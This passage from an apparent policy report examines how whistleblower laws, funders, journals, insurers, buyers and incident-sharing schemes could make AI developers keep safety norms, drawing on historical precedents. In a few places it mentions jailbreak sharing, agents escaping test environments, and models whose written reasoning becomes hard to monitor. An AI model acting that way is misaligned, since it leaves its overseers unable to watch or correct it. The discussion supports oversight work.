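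The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, and does not measure how many insiders kept quiet. AI employees face a further difficulty because they may be warning about a lawful project that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas fraud is illegal and an accountant can often point to a false entry.

Internal warnings can fail even when the staff are well placed to judge. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. In October he told New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (AFP, *'Reckless'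 AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

Transparency helped prompt Coxon's resignation. He described METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a shock, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An outside investigation can therefore increase pressure from employees, including at companies it did not cover.

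According to the same article, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning visible so that people could monitor it. After a news story about OpenAI's model designs, investigators looked into whether the three had leaked secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak was working with Greenblatt on METR's investigation. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denied being the journalists' source.

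OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also alleged a more serious breach of trust than their public letter described, without saying what it was. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, which Korbak called normal security practice, so neither side can produce the full conversations.

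The effect on colleagues may not depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning outside auditors. OpenAI did not abandon them, and in October, before announcing the November pilot with four assessors, it said it had run an earlier pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

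### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, goes further. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the act to the authorities or to a suitable person within the company. Reportable breaches include a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework and materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This helps counter symbolic adoption, which insiders can detect much more easily than outsiders.

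A narrower group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

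Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer, which matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied.

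The protection has large gaps. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 per violation, while the act defines large companies as those with annual revenue above $500 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors and outside evaluators are mostly unprotected, although a panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties. The act also does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Coxon's public warnings would therefore probably be unprotected, as would a conversation between an OpenAI employee and a researcher at another organisation.

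The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who disclose information publicly. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

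Companies can partly close the gap by telling staff exactly what they may share. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access that autumn, it told employees they should share information with METR's staff, except for categories such as model architectures. Korbak wants other companies to write similar rules, so employees know before they talk to an auditor whether the conversation could get them fired.

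## Rules set by journals, conferences and funders

Researchers need publications, money and places on important projects. A journal, a funder or anyone else who controls one of these can make following a norm a condition of getting it, which gives even people who think the norm is pointless a reason to follow it.

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a researcher c, and that a researcher who doesn't comply has a probability q of losing a publication or grant worth V more than the next best alternative. The researcher does better by complying when c is less than qV. For example, if sharing a dataset takes $2,000 worth of time, and publishing in a certain journal is worth $30,000 more to the author than publishing elsewhere, the author does better by sharing when the chance of rejection for not sharing is above about 7%. The rule gives a sceptic no reason to comply if the journal never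 checks, because q is then zero, or if another journal is just as good, because V is then zero.

A rule like this also reduces the fear of falling behind rivals, because rivals have to meet the same condition to get published or funded.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the safety dispute to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, so her instructor contacted Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

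In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already have, and on joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Researchers paused this work voluntarily.

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research at Asilomar, the conference centre after which the 2017 AI principles are named. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that on the last evening a panel of lawyers described how courts and regulators might step in, which made the scientists keener to reach their own agreement. The next day Berg called for a show of hands on a statement that let most work resume, with safeguards matched to the hazard. Only four or five people voted against it, including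 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen.

The vote on the statement had no legal force. But the day after the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support, so the dissenters' funding now depended on following rules they had voted against.

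NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. Fredrickson, by then NIH's director, preferred guidelines to law, partly because he could revise guidelines quickly. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists followed the guidelines out of professional obligation "as well as for fear of losing NIH funding". Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

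Under NIH's *Research involving recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules*, an institution that breaks the guidelines can lose its award. An NIH brochure adds that if an institution receives NIH money for such research, all its researchers must comply, even those whose projects have other funding. Universities that receive this money therefore have their own reason to make sceptical professors comply.

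Scientists did not always follow the NIH rules, particularly when they were racing each other. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while trying to clone the rat insulin gene. Yi reports that scientists there discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and destroyed them only later. An observer in another laboratory at the university wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

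The guidelines largely did not apply to companies without federal grants. The National Library of Medicine says that other federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories then doing such work to comply. This probably overstates the compulsion, because proposals to extend the guidelines to industry never became law and many companies followed them voluntarily.

The guidelines required a laboratory with the highest level of containment for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who co-founded Genentech in 1976, instead contracted chemists to build an artificial version of the gene, which the guidelines did not cover, and Genentech's scientists used it to make insulin in 1978. Yi describes this as bypassing the rules. But the guidelines existed mainly because natural DNA might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, and an artificial gene avoided that risk.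 A rule has partly worked if it makes the riskier method more expensive and a company switches to a safer one.

### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to read all human DNA. Geneticists usually shared data when they published a paper, and from 1992 the project's American funders gave them up to six months to share it. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how this changed at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, proposed that large laboratories post new stretches of human DNA online, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. This would help laboratories avoid duplicating work and make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet understood.

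Many participants had doubts. One said people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see when something had gone wrong. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting. He thought researchers needed more than 24 hours to tell whether a machine was working properly, and that nobody should have to release raw data in real time.

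The official report says everyone present endorsed the principles. Olson doubted that even a majority did, and Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome centre, wrote "I think we agreed" in his notes.

The level of agreement mattered less because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Wellcome made the principles a condition of its grants in 1996. NIH added a softer version to its grants on 9 April, six weeks after the meeting, requiring release "as rapidly as possible".

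Germany's research ministry, which funded the German programme, had a conflicting policy. It let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the US Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that this policy meant the German programme was not really taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, who led Germany's sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million ($12 million) unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had lifted the policy for the sequencing laboratories, mainly to keep its scientists in the project.

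Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its scientists comply under an unwritten understanding. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

The threat of exclusion worked because scientists were eager to join the project, and in Germany it helped that the leading sequencer sided with the foreign funders. Laboratories still didn't fully comply with the written rule. In 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter, for technical reasons, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that only a few of NIH's grantees managed daily release. Even quarterly release, however, was faster than the old six-month limit required.

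Researchers could again avoid the rule by using private money. Craig Venter had argued publicly against requiring every laboratory to release data nightly. He went on to run Celera, a company that sequenced the human genome without public grants and restricted access to its data.

### Trial registration

Medical researchers and drug companies used to leave many disappointing trials unpublished, so the evidence doctors saw was skewed towards favourable results. Registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts and state what they will measure. Others can then notice if the results never appear. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* explains that stating the main outcomes in advance also stops researchers from choosing which ones to report after seeing the data.

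In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered clinical trials (*The ICMJE and URM* gives the history). Doctors had by then argued about the underlying problem for more than thirty years. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling their first patient, and those already under way had until 13 September that year.

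Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. The editors were probably responsible for most of the increase, since it coincided with their deadline. Another source of pressure was a 2004 lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of concealing trial results. The company agreed to post summaries online.

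Registration became normal but not universal. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten top medical journals were unregistered. Late registration was an even bigger problem. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, looked at 108 registered trials published in the BMC series of journals in 2013. Only 33 had been registered before enrolling their first patient.

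Late registration defeats much of the purpose, because the researchers may already have seen some results. But the editor still gets a registration number, and rejecting a good paper for late registration means losing the paper and perhaps keeping useful results from doctors. Editors therefore have a reason to be lenient about timing, the part of the rule that matters most. Registration also doesn't make anyone publish the results, though lawmakers later tried to require that.

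### Badges for sharing data

Journals can also reward openness. In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began putting badges on papers whose authors had shared their data or materials, or had registered their plans in advance. In *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, Kidwell and colleagues (2016) saw this as a low-risk change because authors who didn't value the badges could ignore them and carry on as before.

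*What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?* states that the share of the journal's papers that reported open data rose from 1.5% in early 2012 to 39.4% in early 2015. Kidwell and colleagues also tracked similar journals without badges, and the rates there stayed low.

A later randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* found no clear effect of badges on data sharing. The researchers offered badges to authors for a random half of about 160 papers, and only two papers in each half ended up with shared data. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* reports an odds ratio of 0.9, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0. The trial is therefore compatible with badges greatly reducing or greatly increasing sharing, though it probably rules out an effect as large as the change at *Psychological Science*, where the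 odds of sharing rose about 43-fold.

The trial's researchers suggest that patient data are harder to share than data from psychology experiments, because of confidentiality and consent. The studies also differ in design. *Psychological Science* introduced other reforms in the same month, including fuller disclosure of methods, and its new reputation may have attracted authors who already shared data. A comparison with other journals can't separate these effects from the effect of the badges.

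The trial avoids both problems, but it offered badges privately to half the authors for a short time, so it can't show whether authors share data partly because they see badges on other people's papers. A better test would randomise whole journals and run for several years.

Neither study shows that badges persuade people who have a strong reason to refuse. A badge also doesn't guarantee that the data are useful. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the results of 25 papers with open-data badges. The checkers succeeded with nine papers on their own and six more with the authors' help, but could not fully reproduce the other ten.

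### Impact statements at AI conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS introduced a requirement similar to the medical editors' rule. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and theorists could say that they foresaw no consequences. The organisers also told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Sceptics therefore had very little reason to write the statement well.

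*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements. They covered effects on privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and some included recommendations for reducing harm. They differed in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they expressed, and whether they dealt with benefits or harms. Earlier research cited in the paper found that authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples to follow. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) later collected the statements from all 1,898 papers so that others could compare them by subject, country and type of employer.

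These studies show what authors wrote, but not whether writing it changed anyone's research. It probably couldn't have changed much, because most authors write such a statement when the work is finished. A funder can ask for one earlier. At Stanford, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a rule that required researchers to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a review panel before they could receive certain AI grants. They reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers they surveyed said this had influenced their project's design. The researchers were reporting on themselves to the people running the scheme, but a conference could hardly have influenced the design after the experiments were over.

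NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors say whether they discuss negative social impacts and whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models that others could easily misuse. They can answer "no" if they explain why. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave the checklist out.

Other conferences have similar rules. The main conferences in natural language processing reject papers that lack a section on limitations. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors can comply fully by pasting in a stock sentence from its instructions, which says that there are many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. That makes sense for a paper on pure mathematics, but it also lets researchers avoid the subject in riskier papers.

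Conferences could copy the most checkable part of trial registration by requiring papers on AI agents to report whether the authors tested for a named kind of failure, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and what they found. Reviewers could check this much more easily than they could judge the quality of an author's reflections.

### Companies that don't need a journal

Frontier developers can easily do without journals and conferences. They release system cards and technical reports on their own websites, and their money comes from investors and customers. When OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It didn't need to publish in a journal, which might have required some of these details.

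Conference rules influence company researchers who want publications for their careers. But if a rule requires them to disclose something the company considers secret, managers can block the paper. A strict rule could then leave the public with less information than a lenient one.

Some companies do want the prestige of peer review. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on R1, a model from DeepSeek. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added details about the model's training data and safety in response to reviewers. The journal was reporting on its own influence, and adding details to one paper is much less than adopting a safety framework. But DeepSeek, which ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey, did answer questions from reviewers whose approval it needed to publish in the journal.

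### Cloud providers and insurers

Developers still depend on other organisations that could set conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a cloud provider could require them to publish a safety framework or admit an outside evaluator. Google and Meta would be harder to pressure this way because they own large data centres. The big cloud companies also have a financial reason not to be strict, since they earn money from the developers and in some cases own shares in them. Microsoft, for example, both earns money from OpenAI and owns shares in it.

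Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint safety board to approve the release of their most capable models, but the New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before the board reviewed it.

Stanford is an older example of a supplier that promised to enforce safety rules. In 1976 Cohen, one of the two inventors named on its patent for recombinant DNA methods, said the university would require companies using the patent to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this controlled how anyone used the technology. Like a cloud provider, Stanford would have lost money by refusing access.

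An insurer has a better motive, because it pays when something goes wrong. It could charge less to developers that report incidents and submit to audits, as insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. So far, though, some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liability from policies. A developer that insures itself doesn't have to meet an insurer's conditions, and the newspaper had reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic, unable to get enough cover, were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

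The start-up AIUC began selling insurance in 2025 to companies whose AI agents pass an audit against AIUC's own standard. It mainly serves businesses that build or use agents, so it has little direct influence over frontier developers, although those businesses could pass its requirements on to the companies that supply their models.

### Large customers and government buyers

Large businesses often refuse to buy software until the supplier provides an independent security audit. They could similarly require AI developers to provide a system card dated no later than the model's release and the name of an outside evaluator, both of which are easy to check. A developer could do without one bank's business, but refusing a condition shared by the largest banks and hospitals would be expensive.

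Governments have begun to set conditions on the AI they buy. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a model card or something similar, along with other documents, from companies selling them large language models. This was meant to enforce an order against political bias in AI, so the documents may not cover catastrophic risk in much detail. But the requirement shows that a government can demand disclosure as a buyer without passing a new law.

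A government can also use its buying power against a safety norm. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other developers could see that they might lose government work if they kept a safety commitment. Anyone who wants government buyers to enforce safety norms should therefore try to get those norms written into published purchasing rules, which an official would find harder to reverse in a dispute with one company.

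## Sharing safety information without penalty

Grant and contract conditions can penalise secrecy. Another approach is to make disclosure more attractive by limiting who sees the information, removing names, protecting people from punishment for reporting, and giving them something useful in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is deciding whether to tell its rivals about a flaw in its safeguards. It expects to receive reports worth $1 million in return, but a leak would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. With a 10% chance of a leak, sharing has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company keeps quiet. If only a few people bound by contract see the report, and the chance of a leak falls to 1%, the expected cost is $500,000 and sharing is worthwhile. Legal protection that cut the loss to $5 million would have the same effect, even if the chance of a leak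 stayed at 10%. Either change would give the company a reason to share without its becoming more worried about AI.

### Why pilots distrusted their regulator

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

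In spring 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces American aviation rules, set up a programme for reporting incidents. The FAA promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and recklessness. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the programme ran for about a year "without result". Many people in aviation thought the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier, supposedly cooperative study of near collisions, and most of their organisations opposed the new programme.

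The FAA then asked NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received about 16,000 reports in under three years, though its designers had expected about 2,000 a year.

The FAA promised leniency under both schemes, so changing who received the reports probably made much of the difference, but it wasn't the only change. The FAA also negotiated with the organisations representing pilots and controllers, and agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database. These groups then encouraged their members to take part.

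### How a report travels

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the current rules, in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describe roughly this process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved sends NASA a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA passes it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the names stay on.
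3. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, from 1996, says this normally took 72 hours if NASA had no further questions.
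6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Reporters also receive an acknowledgement, and NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from recent incidents. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard explains that he took this feedback seriously as the system's director because most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

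### What the immunity covers

Reporters receive two kinds of protection. Under the first, which Reynard calls use immunity, the FAA cannot use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Under the second, transactional immunity, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension even if it learns about the violation from another source. The second has four conditions:

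- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Even then, the FAA can still formally find that the person broke a rule.

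The waiver used to cover everyone involved in an incident if any of them reported it. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who filed the report and excluding people with earlier violations.

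People continued to report after the FAA narrowed the waiver. NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and now usually receives more than 10,000, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Electronic filing and reports forwarded from airlines' own programs probably account for some of the growth, but fairly narrow immunity was evidently enough to keep people reporting. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

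This is encouraging for AI, because a government could offer use immunity without forgiving negligence. But a regulator's promise doesn't stop private lawsuits. When the Department of Veterans Affairs copied NASA's system for its hospitals, a law protected such data from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Connell credits this law with helping the model work in medicine. AI companies would probably want similar protection.

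### What sharing did for air safety

Individual reports have led to repairs. In 1979, for example, one of NASA's alerts prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in wet weather. But Bond said his regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The number of reports can't be used as a measure instead, because a rise could mean more danger or just more willingness to report. NASA also has no power to make anyone act on a report. Connell explains that it stays out of enforcing solutions to protect its neutrality.

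The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, analyses data from airlines and others, then proposes measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the whole fall to the team's measures, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

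The FAA's version is more believable because flying was getting safer everywhere. MIT News reports that the worldwide death rate fell from one per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in the following decade and one per 7.9 million in the decade after that. We can't observe how safe American airlines would have become without the team, so its share of the improvement is unclear. The airlines' cooperation was also not entirely voluntary, since an FAA inspector may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't assessed the risks the team identified.

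The evidence for smaller effects is better. Shared data revealed that systems warning pilots of nearby terrain sometimes gave false alarms, and that pilots were learning to ignore them as a result. A single airline could not easily have seen this industry-wide pattern. The team developed two measures to address the problem, and the number of reported false alarms fell.

### The Frontier Model Forum

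The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its members were the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members.

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent a year working out what to include with their experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

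- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Meta signed this agreement in the same year that it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which suggests that private exchange can attract a company that resists other commitments. But signing is much easier than sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange, and outsiders cannot tell whether every member contributes or some mainly read what others send.

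Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A report that a pilot misread a chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a description of an unusual failure may be enough to identify the company. The Forum therefore has to rely more on limiting who sees a report and what they may do with it. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information, including when a developer voluntarily briefs the government about a new capability or an early test result, which suggests that its members still find the existing protections inadequate.

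In November 2026 the Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, intended as a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that could be used in cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Many companies already have their own ratings. If they adopt a common one, a company could warn a rival that a jailbreak is severe before deciding how much to reveal about how it works.

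### Rivals testing and writing together

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on many of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

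Each company gained a set of tests that its own staff hadn't designed. Each also risked bad press from a competitor's findings and gave that competitor a closer look at how its models behaved. They limited the risk by testing models that customers could already use, and both had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. That made the tests easier to agree to, but the findings came too late to affect the decisions to release those models. Testing before release would be more useful but much harder to negotiate.

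Rivals can apparently cooperate on a narrow safety task during a commercial dispute. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its Claude models, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise.

Researchers can also cooperate by publishing a shared position. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that people may not always be able to check models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because developers could train models in ways that make the written reasoning less honest, or build models that reason in numbers nobody can read. They asked developers to measure how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning, publish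 the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

The researchers risked little, since a paper about a shared problem need not contain trade secrets. Their employers gained some assurance that rivals saw the same danger. But the paper did not bind any company to keep its models' reasoning readable, which may require giving up a more efficient design. Its two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later joined OpenAI, which fired them and a third researcher in autumn 2026.

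### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal almost automatically. They usually judge exchanges of information by their likely effect on competition, so whether an exchange is legal depends on what the companies share and why.

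| What AI companies might do together | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks, security threats and testing methods | Usually lawful if they share only what safety requires |
| Lobby for a safety law | Generally lawful |
| Exchange prices, customer lists or release plans | Risky, because it could help them avoid competing |
| Agree to pause training or delay releases | Riskiest, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

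In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging jailbreaks is similar to sharing this kind of information. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, without a special antitrust exemption.

Agreeing to slow down is different from sharing safety information, and good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A successful antitrust plaintiff can also recover three times their losses. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to avoid even a fairly innocent conversation about timing.

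This helps explain why Amodei, who was also calling for slower AI development, wanted an antitrust waiver in September 2026. OpenAI may have been right that its safety work with Anthropic and Google didn't need one, because agreeing on testing standards carries less legal risk than agreeing to delay development.

A waiver would also have to satisfy critics such as FTC chairman Ferguson and Cohere's Gomez, who suspect the leading labs of trying to limit competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accused the labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

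The case for an antitrust waiver to exchange safety findings is weak. Companies that want reassurance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, although the letter would not stop private lawsuits. The case for a waiver is stronger for a coordinated pause. A waiver law would answer much of Gomez's and Ferguson's objection if it named the permitted subjects, required the companies to keep minutes, let smaller developers attend the meetings and expired after a few years.

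### Scientists from rival countries

Talks between American companies don't reassure a developer whose main fear is China. Governments can negotiate, but scientists sometimes find it easier to talk than governments do. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty. Its example is a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Western and Chinese AI scientists discussed "red lines" that AI should not cross and called for global cooperation.

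In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give the most detailed advice on running such meetings, drawing on comparable past events and on research into track II diplomacy, in which people with no official role discuss matters that divide their governments. They recommend inviting mainly technical experts who want to work with others on safety, from at least the United States and China. Adding people from other countries makes the event look less like a contest between two powers. If the meetings recur, organisers have to balance inviting new people, which creates more contacts, against bringing back the same people, which builds more trust.

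Funding should come from sources that neither side considers partisan, and the venue should be fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Guest and colleagues also suggest translators and a shared glossary, since experts can easily disagree about what a word means without noticing. Facilitators should treat the event as joint research rather than a negotiation, and split people into smaller groups if the main discussion stalls.

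Participants should be free to repeat what they heard, but not to say who said it. Organisers can keep some or all participants' names secret, although this may make the event less credible. Publishing an agreed summary afterwards can show that experts in both countries are worried. This can help stop either country from neglecting safety because it assumes the other will.

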